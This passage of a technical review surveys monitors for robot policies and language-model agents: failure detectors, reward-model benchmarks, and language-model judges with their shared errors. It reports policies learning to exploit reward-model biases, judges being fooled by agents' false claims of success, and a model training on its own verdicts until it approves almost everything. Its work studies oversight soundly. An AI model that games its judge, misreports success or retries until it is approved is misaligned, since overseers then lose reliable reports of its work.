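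*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure detector that needs only successful runs for training. Its score, logpZO, comes from a network that learns to turn observations from those runs into random noise centred on zero. Unfamiliar observations tend to land far from zero, and the score is the squared distance. The alarm threshold changes during the task, following the scores of successful runs at each point. The detector can catch a silent failure that leaves the scene looking unusual, such as a part lying tilted on its peg. It might miss a cup on the wrong shelf if the successful runs included other tasks that used that shelf. Novelty can also be harmless. When Xu and colleagues gave a green towel to a robot trained to clean up spills with white and grey ones, it could still succeed. In Li and colleagues' comparison, logpZO was competitive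 with the reward model at some settings that favoured early alarms.

Sentinel, developed by Agia and colleagues, combines two detectors. One checks how consistent the robot's plans are, and the other uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) reports that the consistency check alone caught only 44% of failures in which the robot behaved consistently but made no progress. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% but increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. In a real-world test of pushing a chair, the two detectors together caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes. The vision-language model took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which Agia considers acceptable because a lack of progress rarely needs an immediate response. The consistency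 check is faster, but it requires the policy to generate many alternative plans at each step.

The monitor in *ReAP* is designed to warn of a mistake before the robot makes it. One network is trained on labelled successes and failures to recognise failure in camera images. A second takes the policy's proposed movements and predicts what the first network's internal features will be after the robot carries them out. The monitor then scores the risk of both the present and the predicted future. When the researchers replaced the proposed movements with ones from another run of the same task, the second network's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67, so its forecasts depended on what the robot was about to do. On three real tasks, the full monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.71, 0.90 and 0.80. It can catch a mistake early even when the policy is confident, provided the result would resemble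 failures in the monitor's training data.

In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce the number of labelled runs a monitor needs. They first trained their monitor on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, then on either 52 or 100 labelled episodes from four tasks. For comparison, they trained Robometer on the same labelled episodes. They measured performance by average precision, which summarises how well a monitor ranks failures above other moments across all thresholds. Robometer scored higher with 52 episodes (59% against 46%), but RoboMonitor scored higher with 100 (72% against 68%). In use, RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures on a real robot and 11 of 12 in simulation, with no false alarms in 80 trials.

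| Monitor | What it needs | Silent failures it can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-DAgger | Video, the instruction, a general reward model, and labelled runs from a few tasks to choose settings | Stalls and undone progress that affect the score |
| SAFE | The policy's internal features, with labelled successes and failures | Mistakes that leave a trace in those features |
| logpZO | Observations from successful runs | Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar scenes |
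| Sentinel | Many plans per step, successful runs, and a vision-language model with a task description | Visible lack of progress, through the language model |
| ReAP | Images and proposed movements, with labelled successes and failures | Present or predicted scenes that resemble past failures |
| RoboMonitor | Video, the instruction, unlabelled recordings and some labelled episodes | Failures similar to the labelled ones |

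It is hard to say which monitor is best, because most comparisons come from teams that built one of the monitors being compared. Results also depend heavily on the policy. In *ReAP*'s tests on one set of tasks, a version of SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 0.87 with one policy and 0.53, close to guessing, with another.

### When failures are rare

A balanced accuracy of 0.96 could mean that a monitor catches 96% of failures and raises a false alarm in 4% of successful episodes. The usefulness of its alarms then depends on how often the robot fails:

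| Failures in 1,000 episodes | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 192 | 32 | 86% |
| 50 (5%) | 48 | 38 | 56% |
| 10 (1%) | About 10 | About 40 | 20% |

As with IMAGINE's plant goals, the alarm therefore becomes less useful as retraining improves the policy. If the policy failed 1% of the time, the false alarm rate would have to be just under 1% for half the alarms to be real.

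A developer would need about 300 successful runs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 1%. RoboMonitor's 80 trials without a false alarm are still compatible with a rate of nearly 4% per trial.

### Late alarms and smooth mistakes

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their alarm goes off only after a failure has begun. A robot may keep missing its grasp for several seconds before the stall rule applies, and a fall in the score is little help if the robot has already broken a glass. They do not recommend the method for high-risk settings or for failures that are hard to reverse.

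Robometer also has no direct information about contact forces, so a weakening grip may not lower its score until the object visibly slips. Because it works from a sample of frames, it may miss a brief event earlier in a long task. If a robot salted a soup twice, for example, the sample might not include both occasions.

The alarm may miss goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the instruction is to put the red cup on the shelf, and the robot smoothly puts the blue cup there instead. If the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, neither rule triggers, because both rely on the score even when it rises for the wrong reason. If Robometer keeps the score near 0, small fluctuations will probably trigger the stall rule, but only after its long window has filled. Training on mismatched instructions should help Robometer give the wrong task a low score, but a video of a completely different task is easier to reject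 than one in which only the colour of the cup is wrong.

Retraining could make these missed failures a larger share of the total, because the expert corrects only the runs that the monitor flags. Suppose the policy drops objects or stalls in 15% of episodes, which the monitor always catches, and smoothly moves the wrong object in another 5%, which it never catches. If retraining reduces the first kind of failure to 3% of episodes and leaves the second unchanged, the policy's failure rate falls from 20% to 8%, but the share the monitor misses rises from 25% to about 63%.

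## How robot reward models score the wrong object or place

Li and colleagues' alarm would catch a robot smoothly shelving the wrong cup only if the reward model accurately checked the object and its destination against the instruction. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* tests this ability with RRM-Bench-1K, a November 2026 benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks. The researchers compared 27 evaluators: 19 versions of specialised robot reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and one model that returns probabilities for fixed answers.

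### Four cases that ordinary recordings rarely separate

In a successful recording, the robot moves as it should, objects end up somewhere new, and time passes. A reward model could give sensible scores by following any of these signs. The benchmark therefore includes four groups of videos (the researchers call them contrast suites) in which the usual signs and the task come apart, or the camera misses what matters:

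| Group | Example | What a good evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | Wiping a table with an empty gripper | Score it below an attempt that cleans the table |
| Wrong object, destination or order | Putting a product in the wrong basket | Score it below a correct placement |
| Success later undone | Knocking over a shelf that already holds a book | Lower the score when the success is lost |
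| Decisive view missing | A wrist camera faces the front of a drawer while the robot puts something inside | Report that it cannot judge |

To label the videos, the researchers first listed the conditions in each instruction, such as which object must go where, and decided when each condition would stop counting. AI models then proposed the moments when something changed, such as a completed placement or a drop. People checked these against the video and added any the models had missed. A program then used the conditions and events to calculate a score for every moment. The score rises provisionally during an attempt and drops back if the attempt fails.

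The researchers also labelled whether each video's camera view showed enough to judge the task. The view was sufficient in 715 videos, partly sufficient in 374, and insufficient in 28.

### Judging finished attempts

In 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time. Two specialised models, Flora-Rewarder and TOPReward, did so 75% and 38% of the time. A random choice would pick the most complete attempt 44% of the time.

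To measure false credit, the researchers counted how many of 34 failed attempts from the first two groups scored at least as high as the median score of fully completed attempts at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut, 56% for TOPReward and 72% for VLAC-8B. The sample is small, so Robometer's 9% represents only three videos.

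That 9% also makes Robometer look like a better monitor than it would be. About half of all completed attempts score below the median, so an alarm set there would flag 91% of these failures but also almost half the successes, giving a balanced accuracy of about 70%. A lower threshold would flag fewer successes but probably miss more failures.

Choosing good recordings for training is much easier than monitoring, because a developer can ignore the attempts in the middle of the ranking, while a monitor has to judge every attempt. All of the attempts in the top tenth by Robometer's final score were fully completed, compared with 47% of a random selection.

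### Following progress second by second

The researchers also checked whether each evaluator's score moved in the right direction over the 17,381 one-second intervals in which the label changed. The label fell in 1,702 of these and rose in the rest. In the table, recall is the share of real falls that the evaluator detected, and precision is the share of its reported falls that were real.

| Evaluator | Recall of falls | Precision |
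|---|---|---|
| Robometer-4B | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| RoboReward-4B | 4.4% | 20.9% |
| VLAC-Cut | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| TOPReward | 50.3% | 11.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two images at a time | 35.5% | 32.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole sequence | 24.4% | 73.6% |

Robometer detected about 450 of the falls but also reported roughly 2,000 falls when the task was advancing. TOPReward detected half the falls, but mostly because it reported so many. Its precision of 11.1% is barely better than chance, since 9.8% of the intervals were real falls.

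The two GPT-6.1 Sol results come from different prompts. In the first, the model saw two images taken a second apart and judged whether the task had moved closer to completion or further from it. In the second, it saw images from the whole video and gave each one a completion score from 0 to 100. Comparing pairs seems to pick up small changes, both real and spurious, that scoring the whole sequence smooths out. When they scored the whole sequence, all seven general-purpose models missed more of the moments when the task moved further from completion, but raised fewer false alarms.

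Of the attempts with RoboReward's highest final scores, 93% were fully completed, but it detected almost none of the falls. Its 1-to-5 scale is too coarse to register most changes.

### Why a neat mistake looks like progress

Most of the falls came at the end of a failed attempt (863) or after a drop or failed release (704). Another 66 followed the loss of an earlier success, 54 a placement at the wrong destination, and 15 an action with no effect.

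An evaluator that often reports falls will detect some of them by chance, so the researchers compared each evaluator's recall for each kind of fall with how often it reported a fall overall. The general-purpose models' recall was 10 to 36 percentage points above this rate after drops and failed releases, but at most 4 points above it after wrong placements.

A drop looks like a setback whatever the instruction was, because the object falls and the gripper is suddenly empty. But when a robot puts an object in the wrong basket, the grasp, carry and release can look just as they would in a success. An evaluator can detect the mistake only by comparing the basket with the one in the instruction. In one such recording, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full completion.

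Robometer did better than the general-purpose models here. It detected about a third of the falls after wrong placements, 19 points above its overall rate. Its training on videos with mismatched instructions may have helped.

The general-purpose models take account of the instruction, at least to some extent. The researchers sometimes had the models score the same moment under two instructions, one for the full task and one for a part that the robot had already finished. When scoring whole sequences, the general-purpose models gave the finished part a higher score in 68–90% of comparisons. The Robo-Dopamine models, which are specialised for robots, did so in 29–38%.

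The recall figures may slightly understate the performance of an evaluator that detects errors early. The label includes provisional credit while the robot carries the object, then falls when the robot puts it in the wrong place. An evaluator that detected the wrong destination early and kept its score at 0 would be counted as missing the fall, because its score could not drop any further. The false-credit test avoids this problem because it uses only final scores.

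When a robot neatly places an object in the wrong basket, the cause could be goal misgeneralisation, because the robot acts competently without doing the task. But it may instead have confused two similar baskets or misjudged where to let go. To help tell these apart, an operator could swap the baskets and run the task again. If the robot kept choosing the same position, it would be more likely to have learned a proxy goal.

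### Why the same model made a good alarm

If Robometer were used as an alarm for one-second falls, its balanced accuracy would be only about 57%. Li and colleagues' alarm uses the same reward model, yet it reached at least 96% on each of four simulated tasks. These results are compatible because the tests differ in several ways.

First, the alarm examines trends over 3.75 and 11.25 seconds. Suppose the correct score rises by 0.02 per second, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. From one second to the next, the estimate will fall about 32% of the time. Over 11 seconds, the correct score would rise by 0.22, and errors large enough to hide that rise would be extremely rare.

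The alarm also has to go off only once in a failed run. If a robot misses its grasp five times, the benchmark can count as many as five separate falls, but the alarm only has to detect that progress has stalled.

The alarm's simulated tasks were probably also closer to Robometer's training data, which included 1,709 demonstrations and 1,473 failed attempts from the same simulator, LIBERO. The benchmark's videos come from RoboChallenge, a real-robot platform that Liang and colleagues do not list among their training sources. Li and colleagues did not report balanced accuracy for their real-robot tests.

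Li and colleagues designed their rules for drops and stalls. Liang and colleagues' test of failure detection had a similar focus. Half of its 70 failures were irreversible events such as drops and spills, and the other half were failures to make enough progress. If 5% of a robot's failures were wrong placements, an alarm could miss all of them, classify everything else correctly, and still have a balanced accuracy of 97.5%. Balanced accuracy therefore cannot show whether a monitor detects the wrong object.

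### When the camera misses the decisive moment

The fourth group tests evaluators on videos that don't show enough to judge. It compares 347 limited-view videos with better views of the same attempts. With the limited view, 24 of 26 evaluators were less accurate at telling rises from falls.

In one recording, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed the drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the run a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which didn't show the bottle opener going in. A monitor relying on the wrist camera score would have flagged this successful run as a failure.

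In 22 videos, the camera showed no evidence about the task, yet six of the seven general-purpose models reported progress in 55–99% of intervals when comparing pairs of images. The instructions allowed only "closer" or "further away" as answers, with no option for "cannot tell". When the models scored whole sequences, their scores stayed almost constant, which is more sensible but indistinguishable from the scores for a stalled robot.

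A monitor needs a separate output for "cannot judge". If a box blocks the camera, the operator should move the box or check another view. A low score might instead lead them to stop a robot that is working properly, and a high score might reassure them about one that isn't. None of the 27 evaluators, as tested, could report that the evidence was insufficient.

More cameras can help. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs, using three synchronised views increased its average F1 for rises and falls from 0.635 to 0.727. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into a single image, did not improve.

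### What the models learned from

About 80% of Robometer's training recordings are expert demonstrations. Another 13% come from collections that include failed or poor attempts, but most of those recordings are simulated. Real-robot collections that include such attempts supply only about 4% of the total.

Robometer's progress labels add to the problem because the target score in a demonstration simply rises with time. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* examined 131 attempts in which the correct score fell at some point or ended below full completion. In 75% of them, Robometer's score correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the state of the task, but the difference was usually small.

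One of the field's standard tests can't show whether a reward model gives high scores for the wrong object or place, because it measures how closely the model's scores follow time in successful videos. A score based only on elapsed time, with no input from the video, gets a perfect 1.0 on this test, compared with 0.83 for Robometer.

Robometer's artificial failures only partly make up for the lack of real ones. A cup being dropped doesn't look like a reversed video of someone lifting it, and a mismatch between a video and its instruction is usually much more obvious when the two were paired wrongly on purpose than when a robot puts an object in the wrong place.

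Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should collect and release much more data on bad robot behaviour. They compared three reward models' scores with people's ratings of real robot attempts. For picking up and placing objects, the models agreed with people 72–77% of the time about which of two attempts was better. For using tools, agreement fell to 52–62%, when guessing would give 50%. In one example, a robot told to avoid a bowl knocked a lid into it, and all three models gave the attempt high scores.

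Tian and colleagues then showed one of the models examples of failure before it scored new attempts. Written descriptions alone made little difference, but adding images from real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing. For pouring and tool use, the model improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also showed how the score should change from moment to moment. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the benefit might be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

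One objection is that cameras can't capture forces and touch, which may matter more than the choice of training data. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged these attempts accurately from video alone. Another objection is that estimating the reward model's uncertainty would be cheaper and safer than collecting failures. They reply that a developer with only successful attempts can't easily measure how often the model approves failures.

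Adding more failures to the training data is probably not enough. The data also need examples in which a robot does the right thing to the wrong object. VLAC-Cut's training included real failures and recoveries, and it had the best balance of precision and recall for falls among the specialised single-camera models, but it still gave false credit to half the failed attempts in the first two groups.

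### Training a policy against its own monitor

These weaknesses become more serious when a developer also uses the reward model to train the policy. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They counted a wrong-object failure when the robot failed to open the middle drawer and opened the upper drawer further. They trained some policies on the probability of success estimated by Robometer, which they kept unchanged, and others on the simulator's exact measure of completion. They then ran policies from both groups on a real robot arm. All figures are percentages of attempts.

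| Policy | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained on exact completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would think that training on Robometer had worked. Checking Robometer's accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. In the original policy's attempts, a random success scored higher than a random failure 85% of the time. Against a wrong-drawer failure, however, a success scored higher only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer failures made up just 17% of all failures, so they had little effect on the average:

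0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

The 0.91 is the corresponding figure for all other failures, most of which made little progress and were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain why both outcomes became more common. Suppose training maximises the reward but penalises the policy for moving away from its original behaviour. The best policy then changes the probability of each attempt τ as follows:

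new probability of τ ∝ old probability of τ × e^(r(τ)/β)

Here r(τ) is the attempt's reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average for all attempts was 0.32. Both therefore became more common, replacing the low-scoring failures.

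As a rough illustration, if every attempt earned the average reward for its outcome and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts, and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. These figures are close to the simulation results, although real training can also produce new behaviour that the formula doesn't cover.

Monitoring is much less demanding of a reward model than policy training is. If a monitor overrates a rare kind of failure, that failure goes unnoticed but doesn't become more common. When a policy trains on the same scores, it is rewarded for each overrated failure, so it fails that way more often. Training on Robometer raised the share of failures that involved the wrong drawer from 17% to 34% in simulation and from 9% to 29% on the real robot.

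If the developer then used Robometer as the monitor, it would miss many of these failures. Robometer's published training method treats an attempt as successful once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In drawer attempts from a related experiment, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures exceeded this threshold, compared with 73% of the real successes. An alarm using the same threshold would therefore have flagged real successes more often than wrong-drawer failures.

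Training on Robometer does not always have this effect. Liang and colleagues used it to train a real robot and raised its success rate on one task from 20% to 85%. They report that the robot learned to avoid moving the wrong object. With RoboReward, which often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object, the success rate rose to only 55%.

In a second experiment by Luo and colleagues, the effect of training depended on how the objects were arranged. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. The original policy chose a cube by its position rather than its colour, and Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position. Training raised wrong-cube attempts from 20% to 69% when the decoy was in that position, but eliminated them and raised success to over 80% when the red cube was there. If the policy trained with the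 red cube in the second position had learned only to take whichever cube was there, it would seem to have learned the task until someone swapped the cubes. This would be goal misgeneralisation caused by the reward model's bias.

To check for this problem before training, Luo and colleagues suggest labelling one set of the original policy's attempts and comparing the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace. This comparison correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. For a monitor, it is more useful to compare wrong-object failures with successes, because the alarm has to distinguish between the two.

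They also repaired the reward in simulation. After each attempt, they reset the position of every object that the instruction didn't mention, rendered the images again, and scored them with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no extra reward. Policies trained on this reward succeeded in 31.3% of simulated attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 16.0%, almost the same as with exact completion. A monitor on a real robot can't rearrange the scene like this before scoring it.

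Using a different reward model as the monitor may not help much either. RoboReward gave the original policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.95, the same average it gave the policy's successes.

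## Language models judging the work of similar models

Developers also use language models to check the work of language-model agents that shop online, operate phones or repair software. The judge is often closely related to the agent's model, so it may approve mistakes it would have made itself.

### Three kinds of judge

To build a reward model for text, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. They then train the model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one.

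A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that needs no further training. The developer gives it the task and a record of the agent's work, then asks whether the agent succeeded. The record may include the agent's actions, its written reasoning and screenshots.

A verifier checks an answer against a more definite standard. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups verifiers by how they check. Some compare the final answer with a reference, some run the answer (for example, a program against a set of tests), and some use a language model to make the comparison.

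A language model judge may share much of its training text with the agent, even if different companies built them. A developer may also build both from one pretrained model, or use the same weights for both to avoid running a second model.

### Did the agent finish the task?

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by four language-model agents on web tasks, from shopping to IT administration. Experts labelled each run as a success or a failure. When a second person labelled one agent's runs on one set of tasks, the two labels matched 89.3% of the time.

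Precision here is the share of approvals that were right, and recall is the share of successes approved.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with the final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, which rates a summary of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Hand-written rules for each task | 83.8% | 55.9% |

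The rules rejected many good runs over trivial differences. One rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, so GPT-4o's seemingly poor precision is not enough to assess it as an alarm. If 30% of runs succeed, these figures imply that GPT-4o approves about 15% of failed runs. An alarm based on its verdicts would catch about 85% of failures and flag 17% of successes.

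Lù and colleagues describe four kinds of false success that GPT-4o accepted:

- **Misreading the screen.** An agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one.
- **Claiming success.** After several failed attempts to apply a search filter, an agent wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.
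- **Skipping part of the task.** An agent had to buy a box of cereal but only added it to the cart.
- **Ending with the wrong action.** An agent found the travel time that the user wanted, then reported the task as impossible instead of answering.

In the first two cases, the judge relied on the agent's account of its own work, which may be common. GPT-4o mini's precision was 64.5% with the final screenshot and 60.7% with neither the screenshot nor the page's text. An agent with a mistaken belief can therefore mislead a judge through its written reasoning, even if the two models have nothing else in common.

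Newer judges are stricter. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reran the test on 292 of the runs, and its prompted judges had a precision of 77–89% and a recall of 35–65%. Since 32% of those runs had succeeded, the judges must have approved only about 2–9% of failures, but they rejected between a third and two-thirds of the successes. They were good at detecting agents that repeated themselves but poor at detecting harmful side effects, such as buying extra products, where their F1 scores were 27–34%.

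Results for phone agents are better. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 931 runs. Gemini 3 Flash, given a plain prompt with 48 screenshots, was correct 90.9% of the time. On the runs that nearly every method misjudged, judges built on one model mostly rejected successes, while those built on another mostly approved failures. Two judges with similar accuracy could therefore perform very differently as alarms. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge that checked written criteria one by one agreed with people on 97% of 100 phone runs.

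How a judge works can matter more than which model it uses. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* measures agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Its own verifier scored 0.64 and 0.58 on two sets of runs. An older judge, WebJudge, scored 0.44 and 0.26. Switching older judges to the more recent GPT-5.2 improved them only modestly.

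*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why a stronger model may not be enough. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, so no model could have told these runs from the matching clean ones by reading only the request and the reply. A judge given only that input flagged 34–76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault, and flagged the clean runs equally often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

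### How alike are the mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, their wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed slightly more, and so did pairs of more accurate models.

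This doesn't prove that shared training data caused the models' mistakes. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than the chance figure suggests. The effect on monitoring is the same either way. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

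Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted kappa into a measure called CAPA. It has the same form, but uses the probabilities that two models assign to each option o:

observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. Suppose two models are always certain and each gets 90% of four-option questions right. Chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. If they share half of their mistakes and give the same wrong answer each time, observed agreement is 0.90 and CAPA is 0.46. A score of 0 would mean they agreed no more often than independent models with the same accuracy.

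Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the similar models were often more accurate, but the effect remained significant for every judge after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. Across 130 models, they also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

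The pattern persists in 2026 models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The number of independent judges that would give equally precise results is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 3 and ρ = 0.56, this is only 1.41. Adjusting for how difficult weaker models found each pair barely changed the correlations among frontier models.

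Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together, the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Verdicts were scored against the majority view of 100 people, who were sometimes divided, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

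These experiments used short questions or pairs of answers. They don't measure how often a judge approves a failed agent run because it shares the agent's mistake.

### One set of weights as writer and judge

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied the closest possible relationship, in which one model writes answers and judges them while it is being trained. They turned each instruction into a checklist. For example, a prompt might ask for three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". The reward is the share of items that the judge approves:

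R = (1/K) Σ vₖ

Here K is the number of items, and vₖ is 1 if the judge approves item k and 0 otherwise. An answer that satisfies two of the three requirements should earn 2/3.

After 400 steps of training on its own verdicts, the model's score on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check exactly.

A model trained on its own judgements can raise its reward by writing better answers or by approving more of them. Both changes alter the same weights, and the reward does not favour better writing over easier approval. The judge therefore drifts towards approving almost everything, and the reward no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The judge also starts with the writer's biases, so it may be most overconfident about the answers that the writer is most likely to produce.

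To remedy this, the researchers also trained the model to judge examples with known labels, and penalised it for approving items in answers that had failed overall. They took up to eight verdicts per item to reduce noise, and added recent answers to the judge's training when repeated verdicts on an item were one-sided enough.

| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
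| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model itself, with labelled examples and a mild penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| The model itself, with recent answers and eight verdicts as well | 100 | 77.0% |
| A frozen copy of the original model | 200 | 73.8% |
| A separate model, GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.2% |
| A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0% |
| Exact rules | 500 | 88.9% |

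The safeguards helped, but the tests ran for only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the safeguards would prevent a collapse over 400. A separate judge worked much better.

The frozen copy helps separate the two problems. It could not become more lenient, and the score did not collapse. But the score didn't improve either, which suggests that the original model's verdicts contained little information that could improve its own answers.

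Even the successful judges would make poor alarms. When GPT-OSS-20B judged whole answers from the original model, it approved 48% of the correct ones and rejected 66% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 57%. When it judged requirements one at a time, it approved 87% of the met requirements and rejected 72% of the broken ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 80%. Rewards from this model raised the IFEval score by 10 points, but an alarm that used it in the same way would miss 28% of broken requirements.

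### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

Gupta and Joshi call a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to trigger only systematic errors, by producing answers with that property.

For random errors, they summarise a verifier's quality as:

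J = 1 − share of wrong answers approved − share of correct answers rejected

J is a rescaled form of balanced accuracy, which equals (1 + J)/2. In theory, a policy learns more slowly as J falls towards 0, learns nothing at 0, and gets worse below 0. Policies can tolerate many random errors, but how many varies between models. In one experiment in the survey, a Qwen model improved from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems even though the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

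Systematic errors can be far more damaging. In another experiment, researchers made a verifier approve any answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy on arithmetic fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when training used a correct verifier. When the word triggered approval only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it. In a third experiment, the judge was a language model that tended to approve answers beginning with stock phrases. By the end of training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

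A systematic error is less harmful if the policy can't exploit it. Some coding tests accept wrong programs, but in one study these false passes raised the training reward without changing accuracy on other problems.

### What carries over to deployment

An agent whose weights stay fixed can't learn during deployment what makes a judge approve its work. The collapse in Soft-SVeRL therefore doesn't imply that a separate, frozen monitor will gradually start to approve everything. That becomes a risk if the developer retrains the agent on the monitor's verdicts.

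The agent may also have learned before deployment to write outputs that fool a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained on reasoning models' verdicts learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them. Monitoring those policies with a stronger judge than the one used in training might not have revealed the problem.

As with IMAGINE's reward function, random errors matter more in deployment than in training, because a monitor can't average them out the way a policy can.

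An agent can exploit a judge's errors by retrying, even without learning. Suppose a judge approves 15% of failed runs, and an agent tries an impossible task up to five times, stopping when the judge approves. If the judge's errors are independent across attempts, it will approve a failure in 56% of such tasks (1 − 0.85⁵). If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same task, the figure stays at 15%.

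Real errors are probably partly correlated. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined almost 25,000 groups of eight answers, each group written by one model for one mathematics problem. A rule-based verifier's errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a group, so eight checks were worth about 1.7 independent ones. Some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problems. Checking more answers from the same agent therefore gives less reassurance than the same number of independent checks would.

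A judge can also become less reliable when the developer upgrades the agent. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how verifier errors affect training agents on long tasks. The evidence for such tasks comes from audits that look for loopholes in tests and grading scripts.

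### A judge from another family

Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found self-preference in model judges, so a judge from a different model family is a more sensible choice than the agent's own base model. Among the strongest models, though, changing only the provider may do little to reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

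The correlation between frontier models and small open-weight models was only 0.07. However, the small models were right just 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the frontier models. These figures imply the following rough rates for a second judge that checks a frontier model's verdicts:

| Second judge | First judge's errors disputed | First judge's correct verdicts disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | About 52% | About 6% |
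| A small open-weight model | About 57% | About 33% |

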